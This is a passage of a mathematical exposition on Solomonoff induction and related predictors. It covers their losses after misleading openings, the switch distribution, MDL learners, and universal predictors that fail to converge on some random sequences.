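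### Why the length of the opening has to count

The source that prints l zeros and then 1s showed that the term K(l) can't simply be dropped. Chernov and colleagues prove that the term is also needed when the source is fixed and only the opening gets longer. For any computable source μ that gives every string positive probability, they construct a computable sequence α that is untypical of μ at every step.

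To choose each symbol, the deceiver computes the source's probabilities for 0 and 1, given the symbols so far, with increasing precision until one of them is certainly above 0.48. It then writes the other symbol. At least one of the two probabilities is 0.5 or more, so this step always finishes. The threshold is slightly below one half because an approximate calculation may never determine which of two nearly equal numbers is larger. When μ is a fair coin, a deceiver that always checks 0 first writes 1s forever, which is the run of heads again. When μ is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the deceiver writes tails forever.

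Because α is computable, M learns it. The probability M gives to any beginning of α never falls below a fixed positive constant. Now suppose that the deceiver follows α and lets the source take over at position l. With probability above 0.48, the source produces the symbol that α would not have produced. The argument about runs of heads that end in a tail applies to departures from α too, so M gives the departure at position l a probability of at most a constant times 2^(−K(l)). M's loss on that symbol is K(l) bits, less a constant. If the source produces the other symbol instead, M may do better than the source, but this lowers the average by at most about half a bit. The expected extra loss on this single symbol is therefore at least

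0.48 × K(l) − c.

Most numbers near a million have a complexity of at least 20 bits, so the expected loss on the first symbol after the deceiver stops is nearly ten bits, less a constant. As α gets longer, the possible loss grows without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of α's length. The upper bound for such openings, K(μ) + K(l) plus a constant, grows at most about twice as fast. A deceiver can therefore always cause more loss by continuing, but doubling the length of the opening raises the upper bound by at most about two bits.

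### A deceiver who comes back

A deceiver may let the source run for a while and then interfere again. The theorem holds for any opening, so we can take x to be everything up to the end of the latest intervention, including symbols the source produced between interventions. If the last intervention ends at symbol l, M's extra loss over all later symbols is at most K(μ|x) + K(l) + c.

The theorem also holds for every finite continuation, so it covers the clean stretches between interventions. With ten interventions, all ending within the first million symbols, M's extra loss on all the clean stretches together is at most 10 × (K(μ) + 40 + c) bits. This bound is probably loose, since earlier clean stretches may make the source easier to describe. Repeating the same trick also creates a pattern. If runs of heads keep alternating with fair flips, M includes hypotheses that describe the alternation,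 and these can reduce M's extra loss at each new change to less than it was at the first.

If the interventions never stop, there is no last one from which to start counting, and the restarted bounds have no finite total. Solomonoff's original theorem still applies if the interference follows a computable pattern, such as reversing every hundredth symbol, because the source and the deceiver together form one computable source with its own complexity. It also applies if the deceiver reverses each symbol at random with probability 1/100.

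But a deceiver who keeps consulting M at irregular times forever need not follow any computable pattern, and M's forecasts are then not guaranteed to approach those of μ, even on the clean symbols. In the extreme case, the deceiver writes every symbol and M loses at least one bit on each. M's extra loss over any computable predictor is still capped, so no simple forecasting rule can do much better against the same deceiver.

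### Bayesian averaging without restart hypotheses

Ordinary Bayesian model averaging lacks M's restart hypotheses and assumes that one model in its list is best throughout. Like the two-hypothesis Bayesian after the thousand heads, it keeps following the wrong model until later data have offset roughly all of that model's early lead.

Early data can mislead even without a deceiver. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2011) predicted the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* character by character with two simple models. The first-order model predicts each character from the one before it, and the second-order model uses the two before it. The book contains 84 distinct symbols, so the first model has 6,972 parameters and the second has 585,648. They gave both models uniform priors over their parameters and a prior weight of one half each.

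The simpler, first-order model learns faster and is about 7,200 bits ahead after 26,000 characters. Posterior weights depend on total loss since the beginning, so the odds at that point are about 2^7200 to 1 in its favour. The second-order model predicts better from then on, but the average continues to follow the first-order model until about character 58,000, when the second-order model has made up the deficit. Over those roughly 32,000 characters, the average loses about 0.22 bits per character more than the second-order model does. Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon.

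In a 2008 version of the paper, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij reported a larger effect on Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. The simpler model led by about 40,000 bits after 100,000 characters, and the more complex model didn't catch up until about 310,000 characters.

Both models of English are crude, but the delay also occurs when the larger model contains the truth. Van Erven and colleagues consider measurements that scatter around an unknown mean close to zero. One model fixes the mean at zero and the other estimates it. If the square of the true mean, measured in standard deviations, is 1/n₀, the second model predicts better after more than n₀ measurements. By their rough calculation, the average switches to it only when (ln n)/n falls below 1/n₀. For n₀ = 1,000, this happens at about 9,100 measurements. The total loss from the delay is only a few bits, because the models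 differ by one parameter.

### The switch distribution

Their remedy is to average over schedules of models. A schedule specifies which model to use first, when to change, and which model to use after each change. The switch distribution is the Bayesian mixture of all schedules with finitely many changes. One prior that the 2011 paper recommends gives weight 2^(−m) to a schedule with m stretches, gives weight 1/(t(t − 1)) to a first change at time t, and is uniform over the models.

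For *Alice*, the best schedule with one change uses the first-order model up to about character 26,000 and the second-order model afterwards. Its prior weight is

1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/(26,000 × 25,999),

which corresponds to 33.3 bits. The switch distribution therefore never loses more than 33.3 bits above the loss of this schedule. At character 58,000, the schedule is about 7,200 bits ahead of both models, and ordinary averaging can't beat the better of the two. So the switch distribution is ahead of ordinary averaging by at least 7,160 bits or so. Of the 33.3 bits, 29.3 pay for the date of the change. That is 2 log2 26,000, the same expression that limits K(l) in the bound for M.

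The switch distribution gives half its prior weight to schedules that never change models, so its loss is at most one bit more than that of ordinary averaging. Its running time is proportional to the number of symbols times the number of models, so unlike M, it is practical.

Van Erven and colleagues compare the switch distribution with Fixed-Share, an earlier algorithm by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth for following whichever predictor is currently best. Fixed-Share in effect puts a constant probability on a change at each step, so it loses a little on every step without one. The switch distribution reserves weight for schedules that make no further changes, so its extra loss over any schedule with finitely many changes stays bounded as data accumulate. It also identifies the true model in the long run if that model is on the list, under conditions only slightly stronger than ordinary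 averaging needs. In *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, Van der Pas and Grünwald later found that when it chooses between two nested models of a standard type, its error in estimating parameters shrinks at the best possible rate up to a factor of log log n, which grows extremely slowly.

M already has this protection. Any schedule of computable predictors is itself a computable predictor. If the schedule changes predictor once, at time t, its complexity is at most the sum of the two predictors' complexities, K(t) and a constant. The two text models have short descriptions, so on a natural reference machine M's loss on *Alice* could not exceed the loss of the best one-change schedule by anything close to 7,200 bits.

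Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that the catch-up phenomenon was "garbage in, garbage out", and that the right response was to find better models and priors. A calculation supports this diagnosis by showing that the averaging prior was plainly wrong for the book *Dorian Gray*. Under any probability distribution, the chance that a given rival predictor beats it by k bits or more is at most 2^(−k). The switch distribution beat ordinary averaging by about 40,000 bits on the book, so anyone who believed the averaging prior should have given this result a probability of at most 2^(−40,000).

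Van Erven and colleagues reply that correct priors may be impossible to obtain, and that people have to work with imperfect models all the time. They are right that a forecaster with two crude models should use them as well as possible. But the two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, because the switch distribution is also a Bayesian mixture. It keeps the models and changes the prior, giving some weight to the possibility that the best model early on will not be the best one later.

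## A rule that changes after a long uniform stretch

An opening can mislead even when the source was certain to produce it. This differs from a thousand heads in a row, which would be extremely unlikely for a fair coin, and from a deceiver's opening, which need not come from the source at all. For example, a source that prints l zeros and then 1s forever is certain to print a 1 after the zeros, yet for most large l, M gives that 1 a probability close to zero.

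As with "switch" in the toy mixture, a simpler hypothesis, "always zero", fits the opening as well as the true source does. A description of the source has to include l, so the prior odds in favour of "always zero" are 2^K(l) to 1, up to a constant factor. Observing the l zeros doesn't change these odds.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem about emeralds. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. M gives the green hypothesis more weight because the grue hypothesis has to specify a date. Goodman replied to arguments of this kind that someone who grew up with the word "grue" would need a date to define "green". In Solomonoff's theory, the reference machine corresponds to the language, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022)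 lists the dependence on the machine as one of the theory's two well-known problems. On some machines, M gives high probability to a change at a few particular dates. But on any machine, the probabilities that M gives to a first change at each possible date add up to at most 1, so they cannot all be high.

### The cost of the first 1

Write 0^l 1 for l zeros followed by a single 1. The source gives this string probability 1, and the source's complexity is at most K(l) plus a constant. By dominance,

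M(0^l 1) ≥ 2^(−K(l) − c).

The opposite inequality is the one behind M's loss on the first tail after a run of heads. Chernov and colleagues derive it from the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory, whose idea is to turn M's own probabilities into a code for numbers. An algorithm approximates the probabilities of the strings 0^l 1 from below. Whenever its estimate for some l passes 2^(−k), for a whole number k, the algorithm reserves an unused self-delimiting codeword of k + 1 bits for l. A codeword of j bits takes up a fraction 2^(−j) of the available space. All the codewords for one l together take up at most M(0^l 1), and these probabilities add up to at most 1, so the algorithm never runs out of space. The shortest codeword for l has at most −log2 M(0^l 1) + 2 bits. Adding fixed instructions for decoding it gives a program for l, so K(l) exceeds −log2 M(0^l 1) by at most a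 constant, which means that

M(0^l 1) ≤ 2^(−K(l) + c′).

M's forecast for the first 1 is M(0^l 1)/M(0^l). The denominator lies between a fixed positive constant and 1 because "always zero" has a short description. The forecast is therefore 2^(−K(l)) up to a constant factor, and M loses K(l) bits on the first 1, up to an additive constant. Hutter and Muchnik (2006) state the same estimate in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*. Hutter extends it to every computable sequence, such as the digits of π. At step n, M assigns the wrong symbol a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a factor that depends only on the sequence.

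M's total loss on all the 1s after the first is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on l. The source gives probability 1 to l zeros followed by any number of 1s, so M gives every such string probability at least 2^(−K(l) − c). M's probability for l zeros and a single 1 is at most 2^(−K(l) + c′), so the later 1s add at most c + c′ bits of loss. This agrees with the bound for arbitrary openings, which here limits M's total loss to K(l) bits plus a constant.

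Laplace's rule adapts far more slowly than M. After a thousand zeros, its forecast for a 1 returns to one half only after a thousand 1s, and its total loss on those 1s is about 1,995 bits. M loses about 20 bits plus a constant on the same 1s, nearly all of it on the first.

### Round dates and ordinary dates

The loss on the first 1 depends on both the size and the regularity of l. 10^100 is about 2^332.2, and fewer than 2^322 programs are shorter than 322 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers up to 10^100 have a complexity below 322 bits. A typical number of that size has a complexity of about 332 bits, and Hutter quotes an upper bound of about 349 bits plus a constant for all of them.

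The number 10^100 has a much shorter description, "10 to the power 100". The exponent takes 16 bits in the code that writes each binary digit twice and ends with 01, and the rest is a fixed instruction. Apart from constant factors, M assigns a probability of about 1 in 65,000 to a change after exactly 10^100 zeros, compared with about 1 in 10^100 for a change after a typical number of zeros of that size.

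The probability M gives to a change therefore peaks at simple dates, which Hutter calls magic numbers, rather than falling steadily as the zeros accumulate. If the sequence records sunrises, M gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a nearby ordinary day. Hutter concedes that this looks odd and might encourage prophets. He defends it by noting that people expected major software failures on 1 January 2000, and that the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two.

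The year 2000 example also shows a limit to this defence, since the date is round only in a calendar with the right starting year. Hutter makes the related point that someone who doesn't know when a sequence began has to average over possible starting points, which smooths out the peaks.

### Zeros that never end

If the 1 never comes, M makes only a limited amount of error, unlike on a stream that reacts to the learner's forecasts. Whenever M gives a 1 a probability above 2^(−k), M(0^n 1) is above a × 2^(−k), where n is the number of zeros so far and a is again the lower limit on M(0^n). The values M(0^n 1) add up to at most 1, so this happens fewer than 2^k/a times. For example, M gives a 1 a probability above one in a million at most about 1,000,000/a times.

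According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), M's error on a computable sequence is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of times t. The exceptions, however, are large. After n = 2^j zeros, K(n) is at most 2 log2 j plus a constant, so M gives a 1 a probability of at least c/j² = c/(log2 n)² for some constant c > 0. The square of this error is eventually much larger than 1/n. This refutes Solomonoff's remark that M's errors must shrink faster than 1/n, even for a sequence of all zeros. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, also warn against inferring this rate, because the squared errors generally do not decrease at every step.

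M's estimates of rare events can also be far too high in relative terms. Hutter and Muchnik consider a source that prints a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³), whatever came before. With probability 0.45, this source never prints a 1. On the resulting string of zeros, M's forecast for a 1 and the true probability both tend to zero, so their difference does too. But M's forecast is at least of order 1/n², so its ratio to the true probability grows at least in proportion to n.

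### The last late error

In a run of zeros, M assigns a probability above 2^(−k) to a 1 only finitely many times. The last of these is roughly at the largest n whose complexity K(n) is at most k, since the probability of a 1 after n zeros is about 2^(−K(n)). As a function of k, this largest n is a version of the Busy Beaver function.

Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function, BB, in 1962. BB(n) is commonly defined as the most steps that any halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) explains why no algorithm can compute BB(n). If we knew BB(n), we could run any such machine on a blank tape for BB(n) steps, and if it hadn't halted by then, we would know that it never will. But no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine halts. Radó also proved that BB eventually outgrows every computable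 function, so a computable function can exceed BB for only finitely many n, as *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) observes.

These definitions depend on details such as the number of tapes. In *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, Andreev (2017) avoids this by using the largest number N with K(N) ≤ k. This number also outgrows every computable function of k, and it gives the last time M's forecast exceeds 2^(−k), up to a constant added to k.

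No algorithm can compute a deadline for that forecast. Suppose one could calculate, for each k, a time D(k) after which M never again gives a 1 a probability above 2^(−k). If a k-bit program halts after N steps, it also describes N, so K(N) is at most k plus a constant. M then gives a 1 after N zeros a probability of at least 2^(−k − c), for some constant c, so N is at most D(k + c). We could therefore find out whether any k-bit program ever halts by running it for D(k + c) steps, which would solve the halting problem.

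Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, illustrates this. A short program can test the even numbers in order and halt at the first counterexample. If it halts after N steps, M's forecast for a 1 has a peak after N zeros, however large N is. Anyone with a computable deadline for peaks of that height could settle the conjecture by running the program until then.

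Even when every later forecast is below 2^(−k), the probabilities of a first 1 at the many remaining times may add up to more than that. Andreev also studied the time after which the remaining weights 2^(−K(n)) add up to less than 2^(−k). By his results, this time comes no later than the largest number of complexity k + K(k), plus a constant. The probability M assigns to a 1 ever appearing therefore also tends to zero, but again with no computable bound on how long this takes. By analogy, an AI system that has learned to imitate a data source could fail in a new kind of situation after a very long stretch without errors, which is a reason to keep the source available for it to consult.

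Simpler predictors do have deadlines. Suppose a Bayesian gives weight 1/2 to "always zero" and divides the other half among dates of change, with a share of 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) for a change after n zeros. The probability it gives to a 1 after n zeros is then 1/(n + 2)², which is below one in a million from n = 999 onwards. But this learner loses about 664 bits if the change comes after 10^100 zeros, while M loses about 16 bits plus a constant. M's late peaks keep its loss small when a change comes at a simple date, and some simple dates are too late for any computable deadline to cover.

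### Learners that keep only the best hypothesis

M recovers quickly after the first 1 because the mixture already included "l zeros, then 1s" with a small weight. Many practical learners keep just one hypothesis. A MAP (maximum a posteriori) learner uses the hypothesis with the greatest posterior weight. The minimum description length (MDL) principle selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Taking logarithms turns one rule into the other, and the prior weights become description lengths. Poland and Hutter regard much of machine learning as an approximation to this method, including training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting.

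On l zeros followed by 1s, a learner that keeps only the shortest program fitting the data does almost as well as M in number of errors. It is wrong at the first 1 and must then choose among programs that print 0^l 1. Each of these that is no longer than the source's program contributes at least about 2^(−K(l)) to M(0^l 1). Since M(0^l 1) is itself only about 2^(−K(l)), the number of such programs is bounded by a constant. Each further error eliminates at least one of them, so the number of further errors is also bounded by a constant.

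The method does much worse when many false hypotheses have as much weight as the true one. Suppose a learner has 1,024 hypotheses with equal weights. The true one always predicts zero, and each of the other 1,023 predicts a 1 at a different step from 1 to 1,023 and zeros at all other steps. By step t, the hypotheses that predicted a 1 at an earlier step have been eliminated, and the rest are tied. If the learner breaks the tie in favour of the hypothesis that predicts a 1 at step t, it makes an error and eliminates only that hypothesis. This can happen 1,023 times in a row. Giving slightly more weight to hypotheses that predict a 1 at earlier steps would make all 1,023 errors certain.

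The mixture still has 1,025 − t hypotheses at step t, and only one of them predicts a 1. It therefore gives the correct symbol a probability of (1,024 − t)/(1,025 − t), which is never less than one half. The product of these probabilities over all 1,023 steps is 1/1,024, so the mixture's total loss is exactly 10 bits.

Poland and Hutter distinguish two ways of predicting with a single best hypothesis. Static MDL selects the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its forecast. Dynamic MDL selects a best hypothesis for each possible one-symbol extension of the data and compares their posterior weights. In this example, the extensions by 0 and by 1 tie at each of the first 1,023 steps, so dynamic MDL, once normalised, gives each symbol probability one half. The table compares the learners, assuming static MDL breaks every tie the wrong way. Squared errors are summed over both symbols,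 and w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, here 1/1,024.

| Learner | Forecast for a 1 at step t ≤ 1,023 | Total log loss | Total squared error | General bound on expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 1/(1,025 − t) | 10 bits | 1.29 | ln(1/w) = 6.9 |
| Dynamic MDL | 1/2 | 1,023 bits | 511.5 | 1/w + ln(1/w) ≈ 1,031 |
| Static MDL | 1 | infinite | 2,046 | 21/w = 21,504 |

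Solomonoff proved the bound for the mixture, and Poland and Hutter proved the others. The bounds hold for any countable class that contains the source, so all three learners converge to the true probabilities with probability one. But the mixture's bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w, whereas the MDL bounds grow with 1/w. For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, and so a weight w of 2^(−100), the mixture's bound is about 69 and the dynamic MDL bound is about 10^30. Poland and Hutter show that the dynamic bound can't improve by more than a constant factor, using almost the same example, in which each false hypothesis permanently departs from the truth at its own time. Chernov and colleagues explain the difference intuitively by noting that an error by the mixture eliminates half of the hypotheses by weight, while an error by a MAP or MDL learner may eliminate only one.

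The total error can also be large when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. Poland and Hutter take a fair coin as the source and add N rivals whose biases approach one half, all with equal weights. The expected total squared error of static MDL, counting one symbol, is then at least (N − 4)/84, which again grows in proportion to 1/w. They consider this tolerable in practice because the error at step n shrinks like 1/n for a very long time. In the example of the lone 1s, the error stays large for about 1/w steps.

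Poland and Hutter report that later proofs show the milder behaviour always occurs for independent, identically distributed data if the prior weights fall off quickly enough. They leave open which conditions would guarantee it for other kinds of data. The example of the lone 1s shows that some extra condition is necessary, because a hypothesis that predicts a change on a certain date can fit the data perfectly until then.

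## Random sequences on which a universal predictor never settles

Solomonoff's theorem allows M's predictions to fail to converge to the true probabilities on a set of sequences with total probability zero. For a fair coin, one such sequence is all heads, which looks nothing like ordinary coin flips. But M can also fail on sequences that are Martin-Löf random for the coin.

### Randomness as a bounded ratio

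In 1966, Per Martin-Löf proposed the standard definition of a random sequence. A test for a source μ lists, for each whole number k, a set of openings with total probability at most 2^(−k) under μ. A sequence fails the test if, for every k, it begins with one of the openings listed for that k. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every test whose lists an algorithm can generate. There are countably many such tests, so the random sequences have total probability one.

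In 1973, Levin showed that these are exactly the sequences whose randomness deficiency stays bounded. In other words, there is a constant c such that

M(x) ≤ c × μ(x)

for every beginning x of the sequence. Any two universal predictors differ by at most a constant factor, so the condition selects the same sequences whichever one we use. Dominance adds a lower limit, so along a random sequence the ratio M(x)/μ(x) always stays between two positive constants.

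The ratio M(x)/μ(x) can stay bounded without converging. Each new symbol b multiplies it by M(b|x)/μ(b|x), and these factors can keep moving above and below 1 as long as they cancel out. For example, a mixture could give equal prior weights to two coins, one landing heads with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, while the data alternate between tails and heads. After each complete pair, the coins fit equally well and the mixture's forecast for heads is 1/2. After the next tail, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the first coin and the forecast is 3/8. The mixture's probability for the data stays between 2/3 and 1 times the first coin's, but its forecasts keep alternating between 1/2 and 3/8 and never approach the first coin's 1/4.

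M comes to predict this particular pattern correctly because "alternating" is one of its hypotheses. The toy mixture fails because there is a gap between its two biases. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes a result of this kind for mixtures of coins, which converge if the biases are dense but can fail to converge if there are gaps between them.

### A mistaken proof in a textbook

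Ming Li and Paul Vitányi published two proofs that M converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, one in the 1997 edition of their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity and another in a 2000 article. In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (2003), Hutter asked whether the textbook result was true. Hutter and Muchnik later described both proofs as erroneous and showed that the claim is false for some choices of M.

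Convergence with probability one does not guarantee convergence on every random sequence. Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, points out that the usual argument confines the failures to a set of probability zero, but not necessarily one that an effective test can detect. M's total squared error has a finite average, so it is infinite only with probability zero. To turn this into a test, an algorithm would have to recognise when the error so far had passed a given level. But M's forecast is the ratio M(xb)/M(x), and an algorithm can approximate the numerator and denominator only from below. As its estimates improve, the ratio can move in either direction, so the algorithm may never be able to confirm that an error was large. If the predictor and the source were both computable, it could confirm this, and the argument would give an effective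 test.

### The leftmost random sequence

In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004), Hutter and Muchnik gave the first counterexample, a universal predictor whose forecasts do not converge to 1/2 on a particular random sequence of fair-coin flips. A universal predictor here is any lower-semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. The mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)) is one example, and changing the weights gives others.

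Given any universal predictor M, we can build a sequence α one digit at a time. If x is the string of the first n − 1 digits, the nth digit is 0 if M(x0) ≤ 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. By induction, M gives the first n digits of α a probability of at most 2^(−n) for every n. If M(x) ≤ 2^(−(n−1)), then M(x0) and M(x1) cannot both exceed 2^(−n), because their sum is at most M(x), and the rule always selects one that does not. The fair coin gives each string of length n a probability of 2^(−n), so α meets Levin's condition with c = 1.

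We can read α as a number between 0 and 1 written in binary. Hutter and Muchnik call it, in a sense, the leftmost random sequence, because the rule takes the left-hand branch, 0, whenever the condition permits. No algorithm can compute α, but one can approach it from the left by applying the rule to its current estimates of M. As these estimates rise, some M(x0) may pass 2^(−n). The algorithm then changes the digit after x from 0 to 1, so its approximations only move right, towards α.

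This makes it possible to define a troublesome hypothesis, L. The infinite sequences that begin with a string x of length n fill an interval of length 2^(−n). Let L(x) be the length of the part of that interval to the left of α. L is a semimeasure, and because an algorithm can approach α from the left, it can also approximate L from below. M's mixture therefore includes L. Milovanov illustrates the construction with Chaitin's number, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Like α, this number is random and can be approached from the left.

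Suppose x is a beginning of α. If the next digit of α is 0, then α lies in the left half of x's interval. The right half is entirely to the right of α, so L(x1) = 0 and L predicts the 0 with certainty. If the next digit is 1, the whole left half counts towards L but only part of the right half does, so L gives the 1 a probability below one half.

Now define a new predictor,

M′(x) = (8/9) L(x) + (1/9) M(x).

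M′ is universal because it is at least one ninth of M everywhere. Consider a place where the nth digit of α is 0 and the next is 1, and let x be the first n − 1 digits. L gives x and x0 the same probability, which is at least 2^(−n−1), while M(x) is at most 2^(−n+1), or four times as much. The forecast that M′ gives for the 0 is therefore at least

(8/9) / (8/9 + 4/9) = 2/3.

In the long run, the pair 01 starts at a quarter of all positions in a random sequence. At a quarter of the positions in α, however much data precedes them, M′ therefore gives a probability of at least 2/3 to a symbol whose true probability is 1/2. Normalising the forecasts can only raise this probability.

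The bias lasts even though α has no misleading opening. Neither L nor M gives any beginning of α more probability than the coin does, so M′ doesn't either, and the randomness deficiency never rises above zero. The bias also adds very little log loss. Since M′ is at least M/9, its total log loss exceeds M's by at most log2 9 ≈ 3.2 bits on every sequence, including α. The total squared error on α is infinite, but M′ offsets its extra log loss on some symbols with gains on others.

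### A gambler whose capital never settles

M′ gives L most of the weight, but in the 2007 version of their paper, Hutter and Muchnik added a proof in which the disturbing hypothesis can have as little weight as we like. The proof uses a supermartingale, which we can think of as the capital of a gambler who bets on a fair coin at fair odds and may also throw money away. The capital after a string x is at least the average of the capital after x0 and after x1. Dividing a semimeasure's value on each string of length n by 2^(−n) gives a supermartingale, and multiplying a supermartingale by 2^(−n) gives a semimeasure if the starting capital is at most 1.

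For a string x of even length, the capital r(x) is 1 if x is the beginning of one of the algorithm's successive approximations to α, and 0 otherwise. For a string x of odd length, r(x) is the average of r(x0) and r(x1). Along α, the capital is therefore 1 at every even length. When the digit at an even position is 0, the capital just before it is 1/2, because the branch that continues with 0 has capital 1 and the branch that continues with 1 has none. The second branch lies to the right of α, so no approximation reaches it. Since about half of the digits at even positions are 0s, the capital keeps falling to 1/2 and returning to 1.

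Let q be the semimeasure that corresponds to r. The proof compares M with the equal mixture (M + q)/2. If M's forecasts converge to 1/2 along α, the ratio M(x)/2^(−n), which is never above 1, changes by smaller and smaller steps. When r returns from 1/2 to 1, the sum of this ratio and r therefore grows by a factor of at least (1 + 1)/(1 + 1/2) = 4/3, apart from a vanishing error, so the mixture's forecast for that symbol is close to 2/3 or higher. At least one of M and the mixture therefore fails to converge, though the proof doesn't determine which.

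The same argument works if q has only a thousandth of M's weight, but the guaranteed error falls to about 0.00025. A permanent bias can therefore be too small to matter for most purposes.

### Every universal mixture fails somewhere

Hutter and Muchnik left open whether a better choice of M would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that no universal mixture avoids it. A universal mixture here is a weighted sum of all the lower-semicomputable semimeasures, with weights that an algorithm can approximate from below. For every such mixture, there is a random sequence of fair-coin flips on which the forecasts for the symbols that occur do not converge to 1/2. The sequence is again α, built from that mixture, so different mixtures may fail on different sequences.

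The first step is to prove a weaker result, that at least one of the universal predictor M's forecasts for 0 and 1 fails to converge on the random sequence α. The proof uses a hypothesis that copies M, except that wherever the rule for α requires a 0, it gives no probability to a 1 and doesn't move that probability to 0. This hypothesis belongs to the mixture M, so it has some fixed positive weight. At every 0 in α, M's forecasts for 0 and 1 therefore add up to less than 1 by an amount that does not shrink to zero, so they cannot both be close to 1/2. This argument doesn't apply to normalised forecasts, which always add up to 1.

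The stronger result is much harder to prove. Lattimore and Hutter suppose for contradiction that the forecasts for the symbols that occur converge to 1/2, and use this to encode α as two other sequences. One contains noticeably more than half 1s at infinitely many lengths, and the other is almost entirely 0s, so both can be compressed. Together they would describe some long prefixes of α in fewer bits than those prefixes contain, by a margin that grows with the length, which is impossible for a random sequence.

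The theorem covers every choice of reference machine. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter found in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) that Solomonoff's program form and Levin's mixtures define the same class of predictors. Some semimeasures that dominate all the others are not such mixtures, and Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether any of these converges on every random sequence.

There is no reason to expect an ordinary source to produce a sequence on which M fails, such as α. No algorithm can print α, and a fair coin produces it with probability zero. One could compute α with an oracle for the halting problem, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program halts. A deceiver with this oracle could write α symbol by symbol, and no algorithm could distinguish it from coin flips. Lattimore and Hutter cite a result by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal predictor converges on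 all 2-random sequences, meaning those that pass even the tests one could carry out with such an oracle.

A universal predictor's forecasts can also converge to a distribution's probabilities on sequences that are not random for that distribution. Lattimore and Hutter consider a coin whose probability of heads after n flips is 1/2 + 1/(2√(n + 1)), which is 0.55 after 99 flips and 0.505 after 9,999. The bias shrinks so slowly that the sum of its squares is infinite, so the sequences this coin typically produces are not random for a fair coin. But with probability one, every universal predictor's forecasts on them converge to 1/2.

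### Sources other than a fair coin

*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, extended the counterexamples to other computable sources that are ε-bounded, meaning that for some fixed ε > 0, every forecast μ(b|x) lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time qualifies, and so does a source with memory if its forecasts stay within such bounds. The new rule for α is to write a 0 whenever M(x0) ≤ μ(x0), which is the same as the old rule when μ is a fair coin.

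Saarinen shows that for each such source, some universal predictor fails to converge on some random sequence. The theorem is worded as if a single predictor failed for all these sources, but the proof constructs the predictor after fixing the source. One version of the proof also bounds a ratio from the wrong side. This is easy to fix because the boundedness assumption keeps the ratio below 1/ε², and the argument then works if M has a small enough weight in the new predictor.

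Saarinen also shows that every universal mixture fails on some random sequence of each ε-bounded source, but only in Lattimore and Hutter's weaker sense. The harder result, about the symbols that actually occur, has been proved only for the fair coin. Some restriction on the source is necessary, because a deterministic source has only one random sequence, and M's total loss on it is finite, so M converges.

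### Removing the hypotheses that cause the failure

Both counterexamples depend on hypotheses that are not measures. For instance, the probabilities that L assigns to all strings of a given length sum to only α. Hutter and Muchnik therefore considered D, a mixture of the computable measures alone, and proved that it converges on every random sequence of every computable source. But D is not lower-semicomputable, and they conjecture that it cannot be computed even as the limit of successive guesses.

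The second predictor, W, is lower-semicomputable. In the 2004 version, each semimeasure in the list keeps its probabilities on strings of length n only while the total for that length exceeds 1 − 1/n. From the first length where the total falls short, it gives every string probability zero. A measure always passes this check, but a hypothesis that is missing some probability eventually fails. If α is 0.79, for example, L disappears from W at length 5, because 0.79 is less than 1 − 1/5. Along any random sequence, the contribution of the hypotheses that are not measures tends to zero relative to D, so W's forecasts converge to the source's.

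The proven convergence rates are poor. Let k be the source's position in the list of semimeasures, and let d be the largest randomness deficiency along the sequence. The proof bounds D's total squared Hellinger distance from the source by k^7 × 2^(k + d), up to a constant factor and smaller terms. For k = 20 and d = 0, this expression is about 10^15. Since k can grow exponentially with the source's complexity, the bound can grow doubly exponentially in that complexity. Hutter and Muchnik found no rate for W's convergence to D.

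W keeps some protection against misleading openings. Its mixture includes a computable measure under which a run of n heads, with n drawn with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), is followed by fair coin flips. After a thousand heads, this measure limits W's extra loss on the following fair flips to about 20 bits plus a constant, much as it does for M. The bound for arbitrary openings is harder to extend to W, because its proof puts a hypothesis built from M back into M's mixture, and W excludes such hypotheses once enough of their probability is missing.

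Milovanov avoids mixtures altogether. After each opening x, his predictor selects the computable measure ν with the smallest value of

3K(ν) − log2 ν(x)

and uses its forecast for the next symbol. This is a form of static MDL that counts the complexity of the hypothesis three times.

Because complexity gets extra weight, only finitely many hypotheses can ever have the lowest score along a random sequence. By dominance, −log2 ν(x) is smaller than −log2 M(x) by at most K(ν) plus a constant, so the score of ν is at least 2K(ν) − log2 M(x), minus a constant. The source's score is at most 3K(μ) + d − log2 M(x). A hypothesis ν can therefore have the lowest score only if K(ν) is at most about (3K(μ) + d)/2.

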